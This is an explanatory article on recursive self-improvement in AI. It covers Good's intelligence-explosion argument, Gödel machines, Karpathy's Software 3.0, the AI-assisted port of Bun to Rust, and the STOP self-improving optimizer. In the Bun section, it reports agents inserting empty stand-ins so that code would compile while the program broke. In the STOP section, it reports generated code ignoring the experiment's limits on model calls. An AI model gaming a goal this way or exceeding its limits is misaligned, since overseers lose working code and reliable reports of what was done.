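# Software 3.0 and recursively self-improving programs

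## Learned programs, self-improvement and the idea of an intelligence explosion

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of the field, defines recursive self-improvement roughly as a process in which a computer system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the modified version both for its ordinary work and for the next round of changes. Mathematicians were discussing the idea in the 1950s, long before any machine could attempt it. It became an engineering subject once language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could write working code, since an AI system consists largely of code. Software 3.0, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for software that people make by instructing a language model in ordinary language, is part of the same development, because if an instruction in English can produce a program, it can also produce a new version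 of the program that handles the instruction.

Some researchers expect such revisions to build on one another until AI far exceeds human ability, an outcome they call an intelligence explosion. Whether they are right depends a good deal on details the term leaves out, such as which part of the system changes and how anyone can tell whether a change is an improvement.

### From a language model to an agent

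A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The network is a long calculation that multiplies and adds using numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Text enters in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The calculation gives every possible next token a probability. A small program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

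Training sets the network's weights, without a programmer choosing them. It starts from random weights, runs the network on a passage of existing text and compares its prediction with the token that came next. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training go beyond imitation. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a particularly relevant stage in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Code suits this method unusually well because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Salvaggio credits the method with some recent gains in coding and mathematics.

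A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but what the model can accomplish still depends heavily on its scaffold, the ordinary code around it. *The RSI Tax* (2026), a paper on the cost of self-improvement, calls the scaffold a "harness" and counts the instructions, tool interfaces and control code as its parts. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of commands it may use. The model outputs only text, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold runs that command, adds the file's contents to the text and calls the model again. The next output might be an edit, and the one after that a command to run the tests. This cycle continues until the output indicates that the work is complete or the budget runs out. A model inside a loop of this kind is called an agent.

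An agent that can fix other people's programs can also edit the files in its own scaffold. The hard part is deciding whether to keep an edit. This requires a grader, an automatic test that scores each version of the agent. A simple grader might contain a hundred known bugs. If the old agent fixes 40 of them and the edited agent fixes 43, the edited agent replaces the old one.

That comparison may be unreliable. The three extra fixes could be luck, or the edit could help only with those hundred bugs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of methods ranging from a model's correction of its own answers to automated research, concludes that the success of every type of self-improvement depends on the reliability of the signal that selects the changes.

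### Good's argument

The classic case for an explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Turing himself had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, finds Good describing the mechanism in 1959. The version that everyone cites is the one that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put into a few sentences. It runs like this:

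1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often leave out this condition.

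The first two steps establish that the machine would design machines better than people do, but not that it could design one better than itself, which the third step requires. One success also doesn't guarantee a long series of them, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, which he named the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) explains that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, and the thesis holds at every step, a finite number of steps leads to superintelligence. If the thesis fails, the series can level off. "Unquestionably" was therefore too strong, and most of the modern dispute concerns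 this premise.

Good's argument also requires less than he asked for, which was a machine that surpasses people at everything. A machine that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at poetry would be enough to start the loop.

Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to produce human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation, and the claim is best read as a guess that more equipment would produce more intelligence. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring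 new equipment, so his paper already included both designing a better successor and self-modification.

His forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, was wrong. His picture of the machine has aged much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network with great facility in ordinary language, and he proposed that it learn through small changes in the strengths of its artificial synapses, with reward and punishment as the guide. Those strengths correspond to what are now called weights. (He also thought that the neurons might communicate by miniature radio.)

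### Proof: the Gödel machine

Good did not say how a machine would determine whether a redesign was better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on self-modifying learners since his 1987 diploma thesis, gave the most rigorous answer so far. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

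The machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can start out as any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment so far as anyone knows it, the machine's own initial code, and a utility function *u*, for example the total reward to expect over the rest of the machine's life. The search produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof, until it reaches a theorem of this form:

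*u*(switch to the rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present program and go on searching)

At that point the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of continuing the search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof shows that switching now beats waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The same proof covers the later rewrites this one leads to, so no separate theory of improving the improver is needed.

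Some limits on self-improvement come from logic. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and a Gödel machine must reject any helpful rewrite whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much in such cases either. That seems hasty, since engineers routinely adopt changes after a trial, without proof.

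Practical limits apply much sooner. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among possible proof-generating programs according to their length, and each additional instruction cuts a program's share. In a language of ten equally likely instructions, a proof-generating program thirty instructions long receives one part in 10^30 of the time. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 30,000 years to give that program a single step. Schmidhuber guarantees that the search is of optimal order, but that guarantee disregards constant factors, including this one. He hoped that early rewrites would speed up the search, or that well-chosen axioms would shorten it, but the machine still has to find those first rewrites. Yampolskiy puts the Gödel machine among methods that are optimal in theory but infeasible to compute.

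A further obstacle for an agent built on a language model is that nobody has the axioms a proof would need. A proof that a new instruction makes the agent fix more bugs would have to start from exact statements about which bugs users will bring and how the model's billions of weights respond to each.

### Testing instead of proof

Schmidhuber's own programs of the 1990s had relied on measurement. Their success-story algorithm periodically checked whether the learner had been collecting reward faster since each self-modification, and undid any that had not been followed by a speed-up. Schmidhuber presented the Gödel machine as an advance on this, partly because testing takes a lot of time. A machine with a single life and a goal that spans all of it could fully test only one way of behaving, because the test would take its whole life.

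Current systems avoid that expense by testing on short tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces his proof with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that the methods it reviews differ in what they rewrite, but all accept a change either because the model judges it useful or because a single overall score rises. Both grounds are far weaker than a proof. A single score can also hide a loss in one ability behind a gain in another, and Yampolskiy asks how to rank two programs when one plays better chess and the other better poker. He also expects small errors that no test catches to build up over many generations until the system misjudges its successors.

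### What there is to improve

Changing the scaffold takes fewer resources than any other kind of change. The agent edits prompts, memory, tools or control code while the weights stay fixed. Testing an edit takes minutes or hours, and anyone can reverse it. The gains are limited to what the frozen model can do under the best possible scaffold, and nobody knows that limit in advance. Even this kind of improvement uses computing resources, and *The RSI Tax* measures them by counting the tokens that a system uses to improve itself. The paper's method, SRN, matched or beat the accuracy of three rival methods in four test settings with 65.6 to 71.0 per cent fewer tokens on average, which suggests that the rivals didn't need most of the tokens they used.

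An AI can also help train its successor by writing training code, preparing data or devising better learning algorithms. The result is a new set of weights, so the gain applies to everything the new model does, including its work on the model after that. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) classifies self-improvements first by whether they change the model or the scaffold. Training a large model takes far more time and compute (computing power) than editing a scaffold, so there are fewer rounds of improvement and each mistake wastes more of both.

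The remaining target for self-improvement is hardware. Schmidhuber imagined a Gödel machine with a hundred-year lifetime that spends ten of those years building itself a faster computer. Yampolskiy distinguishes between buying more memory and engineering a faster kind. Buying more makes a system run better, but only engineering a faster kind shows that the system has become better at improving itself. Improving hardware is also the slowest of these routes, because someone has to manufacture the chips.

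Salvaggio reasonably asks in what sense any of this is *self*-improvement. A model that edits its scaffold leaves its own weights unchanged, and a model that helps train a successor improves a different system. Yampolskiy does not require the improved system to be the same one, and asks instead whether the system produces another that is better at the same goals. This test works as long as one states what counts as part of the system. If engineers choose the experiments and approve the results, they are part of the loop, and Yampolskiy calls the process indirect.

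### A test for recursion

The surveys of 2026 call almost any system "recursive" if it keeps its changes and builds on them. Yampolskiy's older, stricter definition requires the system to get better at improving itself. The table illustrates the difference with a program that starts at 100 on some open-ended measure of ability. A single improvement of 10 per cent would bring it to 110, but in the table the improvements continue. In one column, the program gains 10 per cent every round. In the other, the gain itself grows by a tenth each round, from 10 per cent to 11 per cent, then 12.1 per cent, and so on.

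| After round | Gain fixed at 10% | Gain grows by a tenth each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 122 |
| 5 | 161 | 178 |
| 10 | 259 | 436 |
| 20 | 673 | about 13,400 |

The fixed gain compounds to a large total, but the improver is no better at its job in round 20 than it was in round 1, and a team of human engineers working steadily could produce the same column. In the other column, the gain reaches 61 per cent by the last round. The two columns are almost impossible to tell apart for the first few rounds, which is a problem because most experiments run for only a few rounds.

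Gains can also shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, but after a few more passes it stops improving, because a faster compiler still applies the same optimisations. The compiler nevertheless meets the loose definition, since it feeds its output back into itself.

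Even if each round of self-improvement yields the same 10 per cent gain, progress accelerates if each round takes less time than the one before. The mathematics of feedback is needed to work out how this balances against ideas becoming harder to find.

For any real system, then, we need to know what changes from round to round, what stays fixed, and who or what judges the result. It is harder to tell whether later rounds gain more than earlier ones because the improver has improved. Rising scores are not enough to show this, since an improver that never changed would also find some improvements if it kept looking. To test it, we can give the original improver and the improved one the same starting program and budget, and compare how much each improves the program.

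## Software 3.0: programming by instructing a language model

The version numbers come from *Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017), a November 2017 essay by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was by then leading AI work at Tesla. He argued that neural networks are a new way to make software, not just another tool for classifying data. In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions in a language such as Python or C++. Software 2.0 consists of a neural network's weights, which nobody writes by hand because even the networks of 2017 typically had millions of them.

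Karpathy described Software 1.0 and 2.0 as ways of finding a point in "program space", the set of all possible programs. A 1.0 programmer picks the point by writing every line. A 2.0 programmer states what a good program would do, usually with example inputs and the right outputs, and a computer searches for weights that fit. This search is called training, and it works because weights, unlike lines of code, can be changed by tiny amounts.

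Within weeks, Boykis (2017) objected that the essay put too much trust in systems that people can't take apart, and argued that the best way to understand software is to have source code one can read and change. Karpathy had already conceded part of this, warning that learned programs can "silently fail", for instance by picking up biases from their training data.

He added Software 3.0 in June 2025 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, his keynote at AI Startup School, which the startup investor Y Combinator held in San Francisco. He argued that a large language model is a new kind of computer that people program in English. At Tesla, he had seen neural networks take over the work of large amounts of C++ code, which engineers then deleted. He expected prompts to take over more of the work done by code.

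### One program, written three ways

Karpathy's example is a program that decides whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. A pleased customer might write in a review, "Not bad at all, I expected worse."

A Software 1.0 programmer might write lists of good and bad words, add a point for each good word, subtract one for each bad word, and print "positive" if the total is above zero. The processor follows these instructions exactly. The review contains "bad" and "worse", so it scores −2 and is wrongly labeled negative. To fix this, the programmer finds the responsible line and adds a rule that "not" reverses the next word. This raises the score to 0, which is still too low, so "expected worse" needs a rule too. Each fix is easy to read, but there is no obvious limit to how many rules the program will need.

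In Software 2.0, the programmer collects perhaps ten thousand positive and ten thousand negative reviews, labels them, and writes a short training program. The finished product is a neural network that turns the words of a new review into a probability that the review is positive. If the network misclassifies our customer's review, there is no line of code to correct, so the programmer gathers more reviews that praise by negation, labels them, and trains again. Retraining can also change answers that were right before, so the programmer checks the new weights on reviews kept out of training.

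A Software 3.0 programmer writes an instruction such as "Reply POSITIVE if this customer is pleased with the product and NEGATIVE if not", and a general-purpose language model carries it out by continuing the text. The model needs no training for this particular task. To fix a mistake, the programmer rewords the instruction or adds an example or two, and the change takes effect on the next call. The programmer can't prove that the new wording works and has to test it on many customer reviews. The program's behavior can also change without an edit if the company that supplies the model replaces it.

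The newest kind doesn't do away with the older ones. The English instruction runs on learned weights, and the weights run on ordinary code.

### Two things people call Software 3.0

The sentiment program is a prompt that the model runs. Many people also use "Software 3.0" for ordinary code that a model writes but that runs without the model. Karpathy's MenuGen, a small project that adds pictures of the dishes to a restaurant menu, exists in both forms. He first made it as an app by "vibe coding", his name for describing to a model what one wants and leaving the code to it. The app reads the text in a photograph of the menu, generates an image of each dish and draws a new menu. He later found that Google's Gemini would return the finished menu if he sent it the photograph and one sentence asking it to overlay the pictures. According to Aktagon's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026),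 he concluded, "That app shouldn't exist."

The one-sentence version needs almost no maintenance, and it improves whenever Gemini does. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports that Karpathy now calls the model an interpreter and the text it is given the program. But every menu requires another call to a large model, and the same photograph may produce a different result tomorrow. Model-written code takes little compute to run and usually gives the same output for the same input. An engineer can also test it, compare it with last week's version and restore the old one.

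Self-improvement depends on the model's ability to write programs. An improvement has to persist after the call that produced it, and most of what can be improved around a frozen model is ordinary code, from the tools in the scaffold to the program that trains a successor. Prompts are a partial exception. They aren't ordinary code, but the model can still write a better one for itself, and the scaffold can store it.

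### Karpathy's cautions

In his 2025 talk, Karpathy said that language models combine encyclopedic recall with invented facts, inconsistency and poor memory, and he recommended products with partial autonomy. In such a product, the model proposes a change, the interface makes the change easy to inspect, and a person accepts or rejects it. An "autonomy slider" lets the user decide how much the model may do before the next check. According to lennxa's notes on the talk, he advised his audience to "keep the AI on a tight leash", with small edits and a fast loop of generating and checking. Changes of a thousand lines were not yet reliable enough.

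He later offered a theory of where the leash could lengthen. In November 2025 Karpathy, in a post called *Verifiability*, argued that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, whereas Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify. A task suits training if it has three properties:

- It is resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt from the same position. A bug in a saved copy of a program qualifies.
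- It is efficient, meaning that the model can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each one, as a test suite does for code.

Running a company has none of these. Nobody can replay a year ten thousand times with a different strategy each time. Karpathy used this difference to explain why progress is "jagged", with mathematics and code improving quickly, possibly beyond the best experts, while creative and strategic work lags. Dubach gives the example of models that are extraordinarily good at code but answer badly when asked whether to walk the 50 metres to a car wash.

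The claim was about training, but it also applies to agents that edit scaffolds, since they too need a score to decide what to keep. Karpathy later set an agent to run training experiments on this principle. If the claim holds, AI research is unusually open to automation wherever a result can be measured as a number. O'Reilly warns that verification may prove harder than training the models. The theory does leave a gap there, because it predicts that AI will get good at whatever the test measures, and someone still has to make sure the test measures the right thing.

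A different objection is that most software will stay deterministic. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, points out that ordinary code still runs operating-system kernels, browsers and business applications. He reports Karpathy's reply that the version numbers name categories that coexist. That seems right, and it narrows the claim for Software 3.0 considerably. A bank balance can't vary with the phrasing of a prompt. Code written by a model is deterministic too, so if models write more of it, there may be more Software 1.0 than before, with fewer people writing it.

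### How long a task a model can finish

Karpathy's advice to keep AI on a tight leash reflected the models of mid-2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon to track what they can do on their own. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

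*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the following month and gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four to five months. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled faster since 2024, every 89 days, though a correction to its method in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

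The figure is a lower bound because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has few of them at that length. The measure therefore can't show whether the trend since then has continued, sped up or stalled.

The hours in a model's horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs, and the model fails half the tasks at that length. Most of METR's tasks are scored automatically, and Karpathy's theory implies that models will master such tasks first. A 12-hour horizon on them doesn't mean that a model can replace a day and a half of an engineer's ordinary work, which includes meetings and incomplete requirements.

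### Self-assembling software and the Bun port

On longer tasks, a person can state a goal and leave the agent to write its own tools, start sub-agents (copies of the model, each with a smaller task) and arrange them into a workflow. "Self-assembling software" is a fair description of this, but it is not an established technical term and suggests more independence than the best-documented example had.

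That example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such memory mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and rewrites have a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one lacks.

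*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a port from Zig to Rust that took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner first talked with Claude for three hours about how Zig patterns should translate, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. He then had agents work out when each piece of data could safely be released, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran about 50 workflows to do the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude at a time.

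Within a workflow, one copy wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Another copy applied their corrections. At its fastest, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. Sorting out the dependencies between parts of the program exposed roughly 16,000 compiler errors. The agents worked through these errors next, and then turned to the failing tests.

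Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and having Claude edit the workflows to fix them. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, agents substituted empty stand-ins for functions that wouldn't compile. This made the code compile but broke the program, so he added a rule for the reviewers. The agents built much of the workflow themselves, but Sumner chose the strategy and noticed when the results were bad.

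The port merged after every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. The suite made nearly 1.4 million checks on one of these, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test. The model calls cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release Anthropic model, so the guess comes from an interested party. The task was also close to ideal. The old program served as an exact specification, which few projects have, and its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation.

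Even this grader missed some faults that the port introduced. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that adds a file to a list while checking the result. In Zig, the line runs in every version of the program. The nearly identical Rust line is missing from the version that users get, so the file was never added to the list in that version, although the developers' own version worked. The new Bun also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

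Claude Code itself runs on Bun, so since 17 June the agent has run on code that copies of its model rewrote during the port. Willison (2026) checked this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program, though he noted in July that the new Bun had not yet had a regular release. On Linux, the agent's typical start-up time fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. This improved the agent's own scaffold, but it doesn't make the agent any better at porting software.

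### More code and finished software

One engineer's results with an unreleased model and a nearly perfect test suite are a poor guide to what ordinary companies can expect. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had access to the records of a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The chief measured output by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it joins the main program.

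The firm reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The tools accounted for only part of that rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting with AI, relative to other developers at the firm in the same month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46 per cent. Only about 12 per cent came at adoption, and the rest built up with use. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. In repositories from before 2022, the gain was small and statistically uncertain, which fits an earlier experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower on mature open-source projects.

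The firm's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Quality showed no sharp decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-authored changes were not followed by fixes unusually often. He and colleagues caution that neither measure would catch a fault that surfaces a year later or code that has become hard to maintain. They also think the firm is closer to an upper bound than an average, because it has unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories.

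A pull request is an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where much of the world's code is kept. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, which avoids comparisons with people who may be using AI unrecorded. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work unattended.

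| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times the code went with 30 per cent more releases. Much of the extra code may have been padding, but Demirer and colleagues put most weight on the human work between writing and release. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and their data imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If both count equally, the output of one stage is

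*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI-assisted input and *H* the human effort. Start with both at 1 and leave *H* there. Doubling *A* raises output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent. An infinite amount of code would add almost nothing further. The equal weights are only for illustration, but some ceiling follows from any elasticity below 1. It also means that the share of a company's code that AI writes, a figure that Anthropic and others like to publish, can approach 100 per cent without a matching rise in what the company ships.

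Demand may be a further limit. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which would include an AI developer's research code.

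The ceiling in the formula holds only while people do the work that *H* represents. Demirer and colleagues expect the constraint to loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over some of the later stages. The firm in the pull-request study had already begun handing review to AI, before there was good evidence of how well AI reviews code.

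## The Self-Taught Optimizer: a program that rewrites the program that improves programs

In the Bun port, a model rewrote someone else's program. Three years earlier, in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that used GPT-4 to improve other programs, then ran it on its own source code.

STOP is still the easiest place to see every part of the loop at once, although later models have surpassed GPT-4, and the version used in the experiment was trained on text ending in September 2021. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on software for agents, calls STOP a "minimal form" of recursive self-improvement. Later systems mostly add to it, for instance by keeping an archive of old versions, whereas STOP keeps only the latest.

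### The improver and its score

In 2023, researchers were designing scaffolds by hand. A scaffold is a program that calls a model several times and combines the replies, which often works better than a single call. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that a scaffold is itself code whose results can be measured. A model that can optimise code can therefore try to optimise the scaffold that calls it.

A task in STOP consists of a starting program and a scoring function, the utility, which turns any version of that program into a number. An improver takes both, calls the frozen model and returns a new version. The first one, the seed improver, is about 20 lines long, and much of that is the prompt. It shows the model the program and the code of the scoring function, and requests an improvement that is "novel and non-trivial". The whole method fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

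```
seed(program, score, model):
    get several new versions of program from model
    return the new version with the highest score

meta_utility(improver):
    for each practice task (program, score):
        new_program = improver(program, score, model)
        add score(new_program) to total
    return total / number of practice tasks

improver = seed
repeat T times:
    improver = improver(source code of improver, meta_utility, model)
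```

The last line contains the recursion, since the improver appears there both as the tool and as the thing to be improved. The meta-utility supplies the score that this step needs. It judges an improver by its products: run the improver on some practice tasks and average the scores of the programs that come back. In symbols, with *D* for the set of practice tasks, *u* for a task's utility, *s* for its starting program and *L* for the model,

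*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) × the sum of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over all tasks (*u*, *s*) in *D*

and round *t* of the loop is *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

This approach assumes that an improver that is good at improving ordinary programs will also be good at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues call that an intuition. They showed the model the general form of the meta-utility but not the practice tasks, so that it couldn't write the solution to a particular task into the improver. They also found that GPT-4 made fewer substantial improvements when the prompt described the scoring function in plain English instead of showing its code.

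### One round by hand

Suppose the only practice task is to improve a program that checks whether a whole number from 1 to 20 is prime, and the utility is the number of correct answers. The starting program always answers "not prime", so it gets 12 right and misses the eight primes. Suppose also that each call to the model produces two new versions.

1. The seed improver works on the prime program. The model returns "prime if odd", which gets 16 right, and "prime if even", which gets 4. The seed keeps the first, so its own meta-utility is 16.
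2. The seed improver now receives its own source code, with the meta-utility as the scoring function. The model returns two new improvers. Improver A calls the model a second time, starting from the best program so far. Improver B never calls the model and just changes a random character.
3. The seed scores each of them by running it on the prime program. A's first call produces "prime if odd" again. Its second call produces "prime if odd and not a multiple of 3", with 17 right, and "prime if 2, or odd and greater than 1", with 18. B produces a program that doesn't run and scores 0.
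4. The seed returns A, which has a meta-utility of 18. In round two, A rewrites its own source code, with two calls to the model where the seed had one.

The seed's code, which Zelikman and colleagues print in full, picks the best of the new versions but never compares them with the program it started from. This is a weakness because if both new improvers had been as bad as B, the seed would still have returned one of them, and a broken improver would have carried out round two. A Gödel machine would have kept the old program until it could prove that switching was worthwhile.

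### Results with GPT-4

The main practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits. A hidden rule selects some of the ten positions, and the label records whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The program gets 100 labelled examples, a few with the wrong label, and must predict the labels of 20 new strings within a short time limit. Guessing gets half right. Computer scientists suspect no fast method exists for long strings, but with ten bits there are only 1,024 possible rules.

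With the seed improver, GPT-4's programs averaged 61 per cent on problems held back for testing. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop five times, and the mean score rose with each of the first three rounds of self-improvement. A single run could still get worse between rounds, partly because the model's replies vary and partly because an improver that gets better at improving parity programs does not necessarily get better at rewriting itself.

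Each round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4 per run. That fits the limits in the scoring code, which allows 25 evaluations of the meta-utility, each on five copies of the task, with up to 25 model replies per copy (25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125). This is a lot of computation for revising a program of about 20 lines, but the idea was to do this once and use the resulting program on many tasks.

Most of GPT-4's proposals were standard search techniques. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few versions and tries to improve each one. Another was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as the search goes on. GPT-4 also proposed many genetic algorithms, which mutate programs and combine pairs of them. A lot of these cut and joined the text at random points, which almost never produces working code. The sensible ones had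 the language model do the mutating and combining. One improver tried to improve programs by replacing round brackets with square ones. Some generated code also ignored the experiment's limits, such as the number of calls to the model.

The beam searches resemble Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that other researchers published after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't have copied it. But the underlying search techniques are decades old, and Zelikman and colleagues don't credit GPT-4 with inventing them. They consider the new part to be applying such techniques automatically to a model's own scaffold.

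In one run, an improver went through ten rounds of changes. The first adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's replies are, and the second made the improver stop early when progress stalled. A more substantial idea, switching at random between exploring and refining, arrived only in the seventh round. This was unusual, since later rounds mostly tidied up or extended an earlier idea, for example by storing results to avoid recomputing them. The changes also seemed to get smaller. This impression comes from reading the code, not from a measurement, but it suggests that the gains diminish over time.

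### Transfer to other tasks

All the practice had been on five identical copies of one task, so the improved improver might have been useless on any other. Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with enough practice tasks drawn at random, an improver's average score on them will be close to its average on new tasks of the same kind. By their formula, it takes about 460,000 practice tasks to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the two averages are within 0.1 of each other for all improvers of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100.

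The Self-Taught Optimizer paper tested one of the better improvers after four rounds, without further changes, on five tasks that had not been used to improve it.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a string at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assign facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
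| Satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Split a network in two (max-cut, weight of the links cut) | 0 | 587.2 | 742.7 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver won on all five, so the improvement generalized beyond parity. Part of its advantage comes from trying more often. Its code requests a batch of programs at each of three temperatures, while the seed requests a single batch, so it has up to three times as many candidates to choose from. (Improver A in the worked example won the same way.) The table doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, comes from a better way of searching.

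The same doubt applies to more recent systems. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, which found that automatic changes to a scaffold did not consistently beat spending more computation on each problem when both approaches had equal budgets.

### Weaker models made their improvers worse

Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score, 65 per cent against GPT-4's 61, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. But GPT-3.5's mean score fell over successive rounds, and only 12 per cent of its runs yielded an improvement of 3 per cent or more. Mixtral, an open model, also did poorly on the parity task, but its scores declined more gradually, in part because many of its changes were harmless,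 such as better documentation.

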